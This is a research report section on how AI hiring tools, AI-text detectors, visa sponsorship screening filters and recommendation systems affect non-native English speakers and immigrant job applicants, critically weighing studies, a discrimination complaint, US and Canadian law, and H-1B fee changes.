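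Each accent had only two voices, so the researchers could not separate the effect of an accent from that of a particular voice or a flaw in the cloning. Almost all of the low-rated answers came from two of the three models, with only four from Qwen3-Omni. The results are enough reason to test an audio model before using it in interviews, but they don't establish that such models score accented applicants unfairly.

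### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU accused the financial software company Intuit and its vendor HireVue of disability and race discrimination. It filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent.

According to the ACLU, D.K. began working for Intuit as a seasonal tax adviser in 2019. She was good at the job but got low scores on one measure, which used software to check how closely she followed a script on customer calls. She and her manager realised that the software was not recognising all her words. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat and later promoted her to support about 400 other advisers.

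In 2023 she told the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The following spring, she applied to be a seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to take a HireVue interview.

D.K. asked for a person to caption the interview live. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but when she started the interview, the option was not there. She had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes, particularly with complicated words. She answered about a dozen questions on video, most of them about how she would handle situations as a manager.

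Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. An email the next month advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". She believed HireVue's software had generated this feedback, because of the email's return address and generic wording.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade news site, that the complaint rests on a mistaken assumption, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

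If HireVue is right, the argument about inaccurate transcripts and biased scoring largely fails. The complaint contains no transcript or score from the interview, and its claim that HireVue's system was likely to work badly for D.K. rests on research on other systems. The best evidence that software misrecognised her speech comes from the earlier phone calls, when Intuit was using a different system. The claim about captions does not depend on AI scoring, because an applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage even if a person watches every answer.

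The dispute also shows how little an applicant can find out. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, but Intuit had given her only a few documents by the time of the complaint. Without the company's records, she could not establish whether software had scored her interview.

Neither agency appears to have announced a finding. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, the case page from her lawyers at Public Justice, gives no outcome. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission normally keeps such complaints confidential, so the lack of news does not show whether the case is still open.

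## How the wording of answers and résumés affects non-native speakers

An applicant can lose points for how she phrases a spoken answer, even if software transcribes every word correctly. The same can happen with a résumé or cover letter. For example, a bookkeeper who is not a native speaker may choose plainer words, leave out "the" or soften a claim she is sure of. A language model may then rate her lower, even though she has described the right payroll procedure.

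There is good evidence that language models react to wording, but much less evidence about how much this harms non-native speakers. The most direct comparison was between two groups that differed in more than their English, and the best-controlled experiment mainly tested a habit that has no established link to non-native speech.

### Indian and UK interviews compared

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded video interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Each person answered five general questions typical of a first interview. The researchers transcribed the answers with software and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Technical faults left them with 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion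 and storytelling.

GPT-4o and Gemini both gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o showed a significant gap. The test statistics imply that GPT-4o would rate a randomly chosen Indian candidate as more hireable than a randomly chosen UK candidate about 24% of the time, and Gemini about 20%, counting ties as half.

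To find out whether language explained the gap, the researchers ran a regression on vocabulary variety, sentence length, reading ease, and the share of hedging words ("maybe") and assertive words ("clearly"). They measured reading ease with a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Hedging and assertive words made no significant difference to scores. Longer sentences and easier text were both associated with lower scores, so Rao and colleagues suggest that the models score sophisticated vocabulary higher but long sentences lower.

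The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because sentence length enters the calculation twice. One extra word per sentence directly lowers the predicted hireability score by 0.014 points. It also lowers reading ease by 1.015 points, which raises the score by about 0.016. The two effects roughly cancel out, as they do for the other three qualities. Word length still matters, because making the average word a tenth of a syllable longer raises the predicted hireability score by about 0.14 points. That could put someone who relies on short, common words at a disadvantage, though longer words may also come with more specialised content.

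These features did not explain the gap between the groups. After the adjustment, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability, 0.49 for positive impression, 0.28 for self-promotion and 0.83 for storytelling.

Names did not explain it either, because they had been removed from the transcripts the models scored. In a separate test, the researchers added names to 50 Indian transcripts and varied the gender, caste and region they suggested. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on two of the four qualities, but it disappeared in follow-up comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about bias among Indian candidates, but the test did not compare Indian names with British ones.

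### Why the gap is not proof of bias

The two groups differed in ways that could affect how anyone would rate their interviews. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university. The UK participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and half of them were 30 or older. Some questions were about work experience and leadership, and a 45-year-old usually has more to say about these than a 20-year-old. The largest gap was in storytelling, as one would expect if experience affected the ratings.

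The regression cannot rule this out because it included neither age nor experience, so any effect they had would appear as an effect of region. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the age difference and the lack of human ratings to compare with the models' scores. They still find the gap concerning because they say both groups were randomly selected job seekers. But one group came from a single university and the other from a research website, so neither was a random sample of its country's job seekers.

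The study is also not strictly about non-native speakers, because some of the Indian participants, who reported professional fluency in English, may have spoken it since childhood. The UK participants had to have English as their first language. Speech recognition may have added errors too, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors were misheard names.

*Invisible Filters* shows that two language models rated one group of Indian students below one group of mostly older British adults. An employer that interviews in both countries has good reason to investigate a gap of this size. To show that wording caused the gap, researchers would need to keep the content of the answers the same and change only the wording.

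### The same answers with and without hedging

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared a confident answer and a hedged answer to each of 100 interview questions for software engineers. Hedges are phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps" that soften a claim. The researchers checked by hand that the two answers had the same content. Seven language models then rated simulated interviews of ten questions each, 20 times per style.

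Every model scored confident answers higher than hedged ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, about 20% lower. The study's headline figure of 25.6% is the gap divided by the hedged score. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, at 1.30 points. A cutoff of 3 would fall between the two averages, so a candidate could pass or fail on style alone.

However, the paired answers did not always have the same content. When asked about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and impact, while the confident one also uses task management tools. Some hedges also change the claim itself. Someone who is "fairly comfortable" with a programming language claims less than someone who knows how to use it, and an interviewer could reasonably notice the difference. The penalty for style alone is therefore probably somewhat smaller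 than 0.67 points.

The result is only indirect evidence about non-native speakers. Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedging because of its link with gender, citing a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. They give no figures for non-native speakers, who may hedge more than native speakers, or less if they have learned fewer ways to do it. The experiment also compared answers written to contain hedges with answers written to avoid them, and real speakers differ far less. This smaller difference may be why hedging had no significant effect in *Invisible Filters*.

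In a smaller but more relevant test in the same study, the researchers removed articles such as "the" and "a" from answers, since many learners omit them if their first language has none. Four of the seven models gave these answers significantly different scores from the originals. The researchers treat this as bias against accented writing, but they published only p-values, which indicate whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, not how large it is. A full report of this experiment, with current models and other common learner errors, would be better evidence about non-native speakers than anything now available.

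The researchers also tried to reduce the hedging penalty. Telling the models to ignore hedging cut the average gap by 11%, and adding examples and step-by-step reasoning brought the reduction to 23%. Further training appeared to cut the gap by 66%, but the researchers could not retrain the two largest models, one of which had the widest gap. In the five they did retrain, the gap fell by about 59%. An employer would have to check that a retrained model still separates good answers from bad ones, because a model that gave everyone the same score would have no gap.

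### Help with spelling and grammar

Applicants can also use software to change their own wording. The best evidence that this helps comes from a field experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. In mid-2021, before ChatGPT, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton randomly gave half of 480,948 new users a writing tool as they filled in the profiles that served as their résumés (*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, 2023). The tool underlined mistakes and suggested corrections but did not write text for users.

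Among the 194,700 people who completed a profile and passed the site's checks, about 3.1% of those without the writing tool found work in their first month. The tool raised that share by 8%, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Employers' average private ratings of the people they hired were almost identical, at 8.84 out of 10 with the tool and 8.835 without it. Those ratings should have been lower with the tool if it had merely disguised weak candidates. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing made it easier for employers to see what applicants could do.

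More than 80% of the participants lived in countries where English is not the native language, so the result is unusually relevant here. The researchers also reported results separately for people who logged in from the United States, the UK, Canada or Australia:

| Where the job seeker logged in | Found work without the tool | Found work with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Canada or Australia | 5.1% | 5.5% |
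| Other countries | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The tool did not narrow the gap between the two groups. It helped both by a similar proportion, and the difference between its effects was not statistically significant. Spelling can't explain much of the gap, since people in the second group already spelled about 96% of words correctly. Employers may also have cared about time zones, work history or nationality.

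The experiment also can't show what happens when everyone has such a tool. Some of the people the tool helped may have taken jobs that would have gone to other applicants.

### When software writes the letter

Language models can now write the whole application, and this changes what employers can learn from it. A carefully tailored letter used to take time and some understanding of the job, so it was a sign of effort and ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied bids for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

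Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model assumes that writing conveys nothing, so these figures are estimates of what could be lost, not observed changes in hiring.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same site after April 2023, when it gave some members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Workers whose earlier letters were least tailored improved the most. But the correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 52%, including for letters written without the button. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past jobs on the site, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

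If employers pay less attention to letters, a non-native speaker could end up better or worse off. Weak writing would count against her less, but if employers look at work history instead, someone new to a country or platform may have little experience that they recognise. Cui and colleagues did not report results by first language, and they found no change in overall hiring or wages. They found that workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer, although most workers submitted it with little or no change.

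Only one of these studies looked separately at people from non-English-speaking countries. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Evaluators judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% overall, but made their judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate.

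The researchers explain this with a simple model:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

AI makes novices' and experts' pitches harder to tell apart if it helps novices about as much as experts, or more, and easier to tell apart if it helps experts much more. For example, readers might give the bookkeeper's own letter 5 out of 10, because her English hides what she knows, and give 4 to a letter from someone with equally limited English and no payroll training. With ChatGPT, the bookkeeper could explain her experience clearly and get 9, while the untrained applicant, who has less to explain, would get 6. The gap would grow from one point to three.

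An employer that bans AI help to protect the value of written applications may therefore learn less about the applicants whose writing least reflects their ability. The experiment grouped people by country rather than by level of English, so it would be worth repeating with an English test.

### False accusations from AI-text detectors

Some organisations use detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A false positive occurs when a detector flags human writing as AI-written. Most of the evidence on detectors comes from education, and it is unclear how many employers use them on applications.

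The concern about how AI-text detectors treat non-native writers dates from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but almost none of the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

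Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word. Language models tend to produce predictable text, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays more native-sounding word choices, which greatly reduced the false positives. Simplifying the American essays increased false positives. Non-native writers could therefore lower their risk of being wrongly flagged by having a chatbot revise their wording.

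*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) disputed the finding, arguing that there was not yet enough evidence to establish a bias, though one would not be surprising given how detectors work. The two sets of essays did differ in their subjects and their writers' ages. The word-choice experiment is harder to dismiss because it changed the vocabulary of the same essays.

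Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. They calculated false positives from manuscripts dated 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written because almost all predate ChatGPT. They also tested the same manuscripts after a native-speaking editor had revised them. The results for five of the detectors show how much they disagreed:

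| Detector | False positives, original text | False positives, after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Six of the 13 detectors flagged more than 85% of the original manuscripts, while four flagged fewer than 1%. After a person polished the English, some detectors were less likely to flag the text and others were more likely to, so an applicant cannot rely on a paid editor to avoid being flagged.

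The study had no native-speaking comparison group, so it cannot show whether the detectors treat non-native writers worse. A low rate of false positives is also not enough to make a detector useful, since one that never flagged anything would score 0%. And academic manuscripts are longer and more formal than cover letters. (One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

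If an employer used a detector with MAGE's error rate on 200 letters that non-native speakers had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 33 of them. Those applicants would have no obvious way to prove that they wrote their own letters. A detector score is too weak a reason to reject anyone, and an employer that allows AI help has little reason to use a detector.

### When English is part of the job

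How much English a job requires depends on its tasks. An editor has to notice a missing "the", but a bookkeeper does not. Employers can most easily defend a language criterion that specifies both the task, such as answering written pay queries, and the level of English it needs. "Excellent communication skills" specifies neither. The law also limits language requirements, as a later section explains.

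The harder problem is to stop a candidate's English from affecting their other scores. One approach is to score language and other qualities separately. For *Towards Smarter Hiring*, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) collected 3,890 transcripts of practice interview answers by people who speak English as a second language, mostly in Asia. Three human resources managers and several language models scored each answer separately for fluency, grammar, coherence, relevance, conciseness and tone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the managers' scores on all six, though they often failed to point out specific errors.

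This shows that a model can produce separate scores, but not that the scores are independent. In the main test, the model gave all six scores in response to one prompt, so a clumsy sentence could have lowered the score for relevance as well as grammar. Agreement with the managers doesn't show that the scores are independent either, because the managers may also have let clumsy wording affect their relevance scores. None of the six scales measured whether an answer was correct, which matters most in payroll.

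An employer also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 90 for payroll knowledge and 60 for English, while another applicant gets 75 and 90. If the employer averages the two scores, she ranks lower, with 75 to the other applicant's 82.5. If the employer instead requires an English score of at least 55 and then ranks applicants on payroll knowledge, both qualify and she ranks higher. A minimum suits jobs where better English adds little once a person can do the work. Ranking people by their English makes sense only where each improvement in English makes them better at the job, as it might for an editor.

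Employers can test whether an applicant's English affects the knowledge score. Someone corrects the English in a sample of non-native speakers' answers, without adding or removing any facts, and the software scores both versions. The English score should rise and the knowledge score should stay the same. If both rise, the system is marking applicants down twice for weak English.

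## Visa sponsorship questions, filters and job recommendations

A bookkeeper who knows payroll and speaks good enough English can still miss out on a job because of her work permit. Vendors and universities have published explanations of how employers' sponsorship questions and filters work, but not figures on how often these tools wrongly screen out applicants.

### The two usual US questions

In a letter to a law firm, the Justice Department (2022) repeated the two questions it considers appropriate for job applicants:

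- "Are you legally authorized to work in the United States?"
- "Will you now or in the future require sponsorship for employment visa status?"

The sponsorship question gives the H-1B as an example. This is a temporary visa for jobs that normally require a specialised degree. An employer can attach an automatic rule to either question, and the two rules remove different people:

| Applicant | Authorized now? | Sponsorship now or later? | If software rejects everyone without authorization | If software rejects everyone who will need sponsorship |
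|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No | Continues | Continues |
| Refugee | Yes | No | Continues | Continues |
| Foreign student with temporary work permission who hopes to stay | Yes | Yes | Continues | Rejected |
| Worker abroad who needs a new visa | No | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |

If the bookkeeper were applying in the United States, she would give the same answers as the student, because her permit runs out next year.

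An employer willing to sponsor has to switch off both rules. If it drops only the sponsorship rule, the authorization rule still rejects workers abroad, who cannot get permission to work until an employer applies for it.

Staff can interpret the answers more carefully than a fixed rule allows. Washington State University's *Work Authorization Questions Guide* tells hiring staff how to handle each combination of answers. If an applicant answers yes to both the authorization and sponsorship questions, staff must consider the application at the first screening, even for a job the university will not sponsor. They then confirm the answers with the candidate and explain that the candidate would have to arrange their own permission to work. If an applicant answers no to authorization and yes to sponsorship, staff can set the application aside if the job is not eligible for sponsorship. An applicant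 who answers no to both has probably misunderstood the questions, so staff should follow up.

An automatic rule on authorization would reject the person who answered no twice, and nobody would find the mistake.

### Wrongful rejections from unclear questions

Small changes in a question's wording can change an honest applicant's answer. The law firm that wrote to the Justice Department wanted to ask whether applicants were authorized to work *permanently*. The department warned that this could confuse or deter refugees and people granted asylum, whose permission to work is indefinite. A refugee could easily answer no because the card that proves her permission may have an expiry date. A rule that rejected her for that answer would exclude someone who needs no sponsorship and whom the law protects.

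Workers who already hold an H-1B and want to change jobs face a different problem, because their answer to a work authorization question depends on its wording. Their visa lets them work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. They can answer yes if asked whether they are authorized to work in the United States. University of Iowa's *Visa status guidance* suggests asking whether candidates are authorized to work "for any employer", and they would have to answer no to that. Under Washington State's rules for a job without sponsorship, staff must read the application if the worker answers yes and can discard it if the same worker answers no.

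Asking about sponsorship "now or in the future" also groups together people with very different needs. If the job is six months of payroll cover and the bookkeeper's permit lasts for twelve, the employer would never have to sponsor her. Rejecting her may be lawful, but the employer gains nothing by it. Employers can avoid this by following Iowa's guidance and asking when the candidate will need sponsorship.

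Washington State asks only about sponsorship "through Washington State University". This makes it clearer that someone who expects to get permanent residence through a spouse can answer no.

Applicants with limited English are presumably more likely to misread these questions, since "sponsorship" and "authorized" have technical meanings that a dictionary may not explain. A recently arrived refugee is therefore at risk because of both immigration status and language. None of this guidance includes figures on how many applicants misunderstand the questions or lose a job as a result, so the size of the problem is unknown.

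### Automatic disqualification at Employment Hero

Employment Hero, a company that sells software for hiring and managing staff, lets employers turn a wrong answer into a rejection. According to Employment Hero's *Set up automated candidate filtering using AI screening suggestions*, the process works as follows:

1. An AI tool reads the job description and suggests screening questions, for example about licences, weekend availability or work rights.
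2. The employer adds the questions one at a time or all together. If it writes its own question, another tool can convert it into a fixed set of answers.
3. For requirements the employer considers essential, it can switch on automatic disqualification.
4. Any candidate who picks a disqualifying answer moves to a "disqualified" stage without manual review.

The company gives "full work rights" as an example of an essential requirement. The phrase is ambiguous for someone like the bookkeeper. If her permit lets her work full time for any employer until next year, she could honestly answer either yes or no.

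The company recommends multiple-choice or dropdown questions because the software cannot filter on free text. With these, she cannot explain that her permit lasts until next autumn and that she may then qualify for residence, as she could in an open text box. An employer that accepts every suggested question at once could also end up with a work-rights rule without having decided whether it would sponsor anyone.

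Employment Hero was still offering instructions for this feature in April 2026, so it is very probably still in use.

### Hired's sponsorship filter

A filter can also remove people before they apply. Hired was a marketplace where candidates posted profiles and employers searched for people to interview. Employers saw all relevant candidates by default but could tick a box labelled "Candidates who don't require sponsorship". Hired's *Sponsorship Filter* explains that ticking it removed non-citizens from an employer's suggestions if they had no visa for the job's location or if their visa would expire.

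The filter therefore did not distinguish between a person who needed a visa immediately and one who might need an extension in three years. It also removed people who wanted to transfer an existing visa to a new employer. It did not remove green card holders (permanent residents), whose status doesn't depend on a job. It could not select only citizens, because Hired did not ask about citizenship.

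The filter was carefully designed in some ways, since it used candidates' own answers about their visa needs rather than guessing from a foreign degree or name. But candidates it removed were less likely to notice than those rejected by a knockout question. They had not applied for anything, so they got fewer invitations to interview but no refusal.

Hired no longer operates as a separate marketplace. LHH, a recruitment company owned by the Adecco Group, took over its services on June 14, 2024. LHH's notice of the change does not mention the filter, so it is safest to treat the filter as a past example.

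### Whom US law protects

The main US law on this subject is section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It prohibits employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status in hiring, firing and recruitment. According to the Justice Department's letter, this prohibition protects US citizens and nationals, recent permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum.

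People on temporary visas, such as H-1B workers and foreign students, are not on that list, so an employer can usually refuse to sponsor them. The University of Virginia's *Recruiting Temporary Visa Holders* summarises advice from the Justice Department office that enforces the law. According to that advice, an employer does not have to sponsor anyone, may exclude all candidates who need sponsorship and may say so in the job advertisement. It may also hire a student who has permission to work now and dismiss the student when that permission ends.

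Temporary visa holders with permission to work do have protection against discrimination by national origin and against demands for particular documents. An employer that sponsored British applicants but turned away Indian applicants with the same visa needs would risk a claim of national-origin discrimination. The Justice Department also warns that employers who select by immigration status might be liable under other laws. It cites statutes in California and Illinois and a 2020 federal case in Florida against Procter & Gamble.

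The legal risk of automated screening depends largely on which fact triggers a rejection. A rule that rejects applicants who say they need sponsorship mostly affects people whom section 1324b does not protect. A model that uses a foreign degree to predict that an applicant will need sponsorship would also reject citizens and refugees who studied abroad, and they could have a claim.

### When favouring visa holders is unlawful

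The law protects citizens and refugees but not temporary visa holders, so an employer that prefers visa holders can violate it. Some staffing firms prefer them, and the Justice Department has pursued cases over this preference since relaunching its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025.

Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, an IT company in Virginia, posted AI-generated advertisements limited to applicants with H-1B, OPT or H-4 visas, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements* (2026). (OPT gives foreign students temporary permission to work in their field, and H-4 visas are for the families of H-1B workers.) The department said it made no difference whether an employee, a recruiter or an AI tool had drafted the text. The company agreed to pay $9,460, according to *Justice Department fines IT company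 for AI job ads excluding US workers*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The same principle would apply to a large employer that publishes thousands of generated advertisements without checking them.

Other companies paid more for ads that people presumably wrote. Epik Solutions, a recruiter in California, paid $71,916 in the Justice Department's first settlement under the relaunched initiative. In April 2026, Compunnel Software Group agreed to a $313,420 settlement over job ads that excluded citizens and permanent residents, according to IANS's *US secures $313K settlement over bias against American workers in job ads*.

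The largest of these cases concerned a company's recruitment methods rather than the wording of its advertisements. An employer that wants to sponsor a worker for permanent residence normally has to advertise the job first and show that no qualified US worker is available. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten such jobs, made up of $1.2 million in penalties and a $2 million fund for people who lost the chance to apply. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its public careers site, required paper applications by post and advertised on the radio late at night.

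These are settlements, so no court tested the evidence, but they still show the legal risk of filters. An employer can use the same recorded answer to remove applicants who need sponsorship, which is lawful, or to remove everybody who doesn't, which is probably unlawful. A ranking model trained on the past choices of a firm that favoured visa holders could learn the second pattern even if nobody wrote it as a rule.

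### A different limit in Canada

Hired asked people who wanted to work in the United States two questions about work authorization, but asked only one for Canada because it understood Canadian law to allow fewer such questions. As a result, it knew whether a candidate could currently work in Canada, but not whether she would need help with a visa later.

In the United States, the same tick box therefore removed the student with temporary work permission from the employer's suggestions, but in Canada she stayed in them and could explain her plans at an interview.

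The word "permanently", which worries the Justice Department, was also at issue in an Ontario court case. Imperial Oil required applicants for an engineering job to be eligible to work in Canada permanently. Muhammad Haseeb, an international student who was about to qualify for a three-year work permit, said he met the requirement and lost his job offer when he could not prove it. Ontario's human rights tribunal found that the requirement discriminated by citizenship. A lower court overturned that decision, but the province's Court of Appeal restored it in 2023. In the United States, section 1324b would not have protected Haseeb from the same requirement, because he held a temporary visa.

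The Canadian approach postpones the discussion until someone has read the application, but it does not remove the employer's problem, since a permit may still expire.

### What H-1B sponsorship costs now

Employers that reject everyone who needs sponsorship often have cost in mind, and in the past 15 months the cost of an H-1B has changed repeatedly. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, traces what happened next:

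- **October 2025:** The government explained that the fee applied only to workers outside the United States. Students already in the country could change to an H-1B without paying it.
- **June 2026:** A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down as an unlawful tax.
- **September 2026:** Trump extended the fee for another year, and a judge in a separate case then blocked it.
- **November 2026:** The fee remained suspended while the court cases continued.

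In July, an appeals court refused the government's request to pause the Massachusetts ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). For now, most employers pay about $3,380 in government filing fees, the law firm Greenberg Traurig estimates, plus any legal fees.

Applicants don't state where they are when they answer the sponsorship question. An employer that began rejecting everyone who answered yes because of the $100,000 fee would therefore also have rejected graduates already in the country, for whom it would not have owed the fee. If it has not changed the setting since June, it is still rejecting applicants to avoid a fee that nobody can currently collect.

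In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265, on top of existing charges, for all petitions that count towards the annual limit on new H-1Bs. This would raise a typical employer's government fees for a graduate already in the United States from $3,380 to $106,645. Workers already counted towards the limit would normally be exempt if they were only changing employers. The proposal is not yet in force, and AIP expects legal challenges.

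An employer willing to sponsor a worker may still not get a visa. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026* gives the annual H-1B limit as 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. When there were too many registrations, the government used to choose at random. Seyfarth's *Higher Wage Levels, Better Odds* (2025) describes the new system, which favours higher-paid workers. A job at the highest of four official wage levels gets four entries in the draw, and a job at the lowest gets one.

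This makes sponsorship less certain for people starting their careers. An employer could reasonably hesitate to sponsor a graduate whose pay gives her only one entry, but a yes-or-no answer about needing sponsorship doesn't show whether an applicant is in her position or is a senior specialist with four entries. The bookkeeper may not qualify at all, because bookkeeping often doesn't require the specialised degree needed for an H-1B. If so, an employer that would sponsor an accountant for an H-1B could not do the same for her.

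Employers seem to have responded strongly to these changes. Mehta (2026), in *Additional H-1B Barriers Outside the Statute*, cites government figures showing that registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms fell 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055. Both the fee and the new selection system were in place by then, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Mehta, an immigration lawyer, also points out that the fall does not show that US workers benefited. He describes a further deterrent, a September 2026 order for agencies to consider an employer's recent and planned layoffs when handling its H-1B cases.

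### How past clicks shape recommendations

Recommendation systems can put immigrants at a disadvantage even when candidates aren't asked about visas. Many learn from records of which profiles recruiters open and which people they contact or hire, then rank new candidates by how likely a recruiter is to respond to them. If recruiters have tended to pass over immigrants, the system can learn to rank similar people lower.

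The ranking then affects the data the system learns from. Suppose that recruiters view 1,000 profiles of local candidates and 1,000 of equally qualified immigrants. They contact 50 locals and 45 immigrants, a gap of 10%. The system then moves locals up the list. Recruiters look mostly at the top, so the next month they view 1,200 local profiles and 800 immigrant ones. Even if they contact each group at the same rate as before, they now contact 60 locals and 36 immigrants, a gap of 40%.

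A system that learns from the total number of contacts would rank immigrants lower again. If it used contacts per view instead, there would still be a gap of 10%. Correcting for position can therefore stop the gap from growing, but it does not remove the recruiters' original preference.

Data on past hires creates a similar problem. If an employer spent ten years rejecting everyone who needed sponsorship, its records contain almost no successful employees who needed it. A model trained on those records may keep ranking applicants who need sponsorship low after the employer has decided to sponsor.

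The range of vacancies a job seeker sees can narrow in the same way. If earlier immigrants clicked mainly on warehouse jobs because those employers replied to them, a system that recommends what similar users clicked on may show warehouse jobs to a newly arrived bookkeeper. She will then click mostly on jobs from that list.

### Recruiters' choices on a Swiss platform

The best evidence that recruiters' clicks contain this kind of bias comes from Switzerland. In *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) followed about 43,000 recruiters as they searched for candidates on the Swiss public employment service's website. The researchers recorded which profiles appeared in a search, which ones a recruiter opened and whether the recruiter then contacted the person. They used machine learning to adjust for everything else a recruiter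 could see in a profile.

Recruiters contacted people from immigrant and minority ethnic groups 4% to 19% less often than otherwise similar Swiss citizens from the majority group, depending on country of origin. The researchers found no evidence that recruiters spent less time on minority candidates' profiles, which makes inattention a less likely cause of the gap.

The study observed how recruiters behaved when filling real vacancies, so it avoids the main weakness of experiments with invented résumés. However, the researchers could adjust only for what the platform displayed, and they measured contacts, not job offers. The recruiters' choices of whom to contact contained a bias that a recommendation system trained on them could learn. Because the study measured decisions by people, it does not show that such a system made the gap larger.

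The study does not isolate visa status either. People registered with a public employment service can presumably work in the country already, so sponsorship costs probably do not explain most of the gap. Recruiters may have reacted to ethnicity, doubted candidates' language skills or wrongly assumed they would need a permit.

### Job suggestions by nationality

Language models can also recommend jobs directly. In an early test, Salinas, Shah and colleagues asked ChatGPT and LLaMA to suggest jobs for people of different nationalities and genders (*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, 2023). Both models consistently suggested lower-paying jobs for Mexican workers and were more likely to suggest secretarial work to women.

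Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The prompts also gave the models little information besides identity. A model given a full work history may rely less on nationality.

Newer tests by Chen and Xiao and by Tan and colleagues gave mixed results, but they covered ethnic background and the assessment of candidates, not job suggestions, so they don't settle whether a current model would still suggest worse jobs to a Mexican bookkeeper than to a Canadian one. Repeating the 2023 test with full résumés would answer that directly.

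### A paired test for visa status

None of these experiments varied only an applicant's visa status, and neither did the résumé studies of disability, employment gaps and ethnic background. They therefore do not show whether an AI ranking system ranks candidates lower for needing sponsorship, or by how much.

A paired test could measure this. The researcher would write a set of realistic résumés and keep the name, degree, experience and wording of each one fixed. Only one line would change:

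- US citizen
- refugee with indefinite permission to work
- authorized to work until 2028, then needs sponsorship
- needs sponsorship now

Because employers may lawfully refuse to sponsor, the job advertisement has to vary as well. One version would offer sponsorship, another would rule it out and a third would not mention it. The main measure would be:

visa penalty = average score of the citizen version − average score of the version that needs sponsorship

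If the advertisement offers sponsorship, the penalty for needing it should be close to zero, because the employer has already agreed to provide it. If the advertisement does not mention sponsorship, a penalty would show that the system was making the employer's decision. The refugee's score should match the citizen's in all three versions, since neither needs sponsorship and the law protects both.

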